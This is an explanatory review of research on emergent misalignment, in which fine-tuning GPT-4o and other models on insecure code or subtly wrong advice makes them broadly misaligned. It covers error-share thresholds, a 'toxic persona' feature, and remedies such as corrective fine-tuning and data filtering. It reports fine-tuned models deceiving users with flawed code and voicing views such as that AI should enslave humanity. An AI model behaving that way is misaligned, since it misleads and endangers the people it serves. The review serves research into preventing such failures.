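Training a model on wrong answers can cause it to misbehave. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with a program that had security flaws and no warning to the user. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

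The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Flawed code alone doesn't cause it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, they report that the effect disappeared when the requests gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on security. The same flawed programs were then appropriate responses, so training on them didn't teach the model to deceive its users.

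*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to wrong advice. The team had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect responses to 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on the incorrect responses made the model broadly misaligned, whichever field they came from, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected similarly, so the fine-tuning did more than undo that training.

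Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect responses, keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the responses were incorrect. With insecure code, 75% was enough to cause mild misalignment. These results apply only to the datasets and tests used. They caution that the percentages are not lower bounds, because other research has changed models' behavior with much smaller shares.

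Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with quotations from morally questionable characters, which they call the "toxic persona" feature. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning responses were incorrect, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better, so the feature appears to help cause the misalignment.

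Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested GPT-4o on similar mixtures in four fields. Their graphs show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal examples were wrong, and none from code at any share. Their conclusion contradicts those graphs by describing a dramatic loss of safety at 10%. The study therefore leaves the threshold uncertain, though it suggests that the threshold varies with the data and the test.

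Removing wrong answers before fine-tuning can prevent this kind of misbehavior, but training on good answers afterward may also work. Wang and colleagues further trained the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code, using about 120 correct programs, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on correct programs. Good examples in pretraining did not prevent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less affected than the others.

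*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) cautions that data that passes a screen can still change a model's behavior. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that tries to predict the effect of training data instead of judging only its content. On 1,000 ordinary chat examples, the filter led to the least added misalignment in all four models tested, though a simpler classifier tied with it in one. Discarding a random half of the examples gave the worst result in three of the four models, so the benefit did not come from using less data.

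### Why fine-tuning differs from scattered errors in pretraining

These experiments don't imply that a few wrong dates in a pretraining corpus will make a model malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of characters in pretraining, including some who give bad advice. If fine-tuning then rewards bad advice, the model can lower its loss by imitating such a character more often. That character has other traits, such as contempt for people or a willingness to break the law, so the model's answers to unrelated questions change too.

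Scattered errors in pretraining are much less likely to have this effect. They come from many authors, most of whom made honest mistakes, and they sit among correct statements on the same subjects. A model can also associate falsehoods with unreliable sources, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, without imitating those sources everywhere. In the fine-tuning data, by contrast, every wrong answer is a reply from the assistant, and the replies share a pattern.

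Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether the form of the text matters. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did, even in other models. The question-and-answer format therefore seems to matter as well as the content, although the study tested fine-tuning, not pretraining from scratch.

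The narrowness of the data matters too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training on a single narrow task is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. A pretraining corpus is far more varied than 6,000 replies about health. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.
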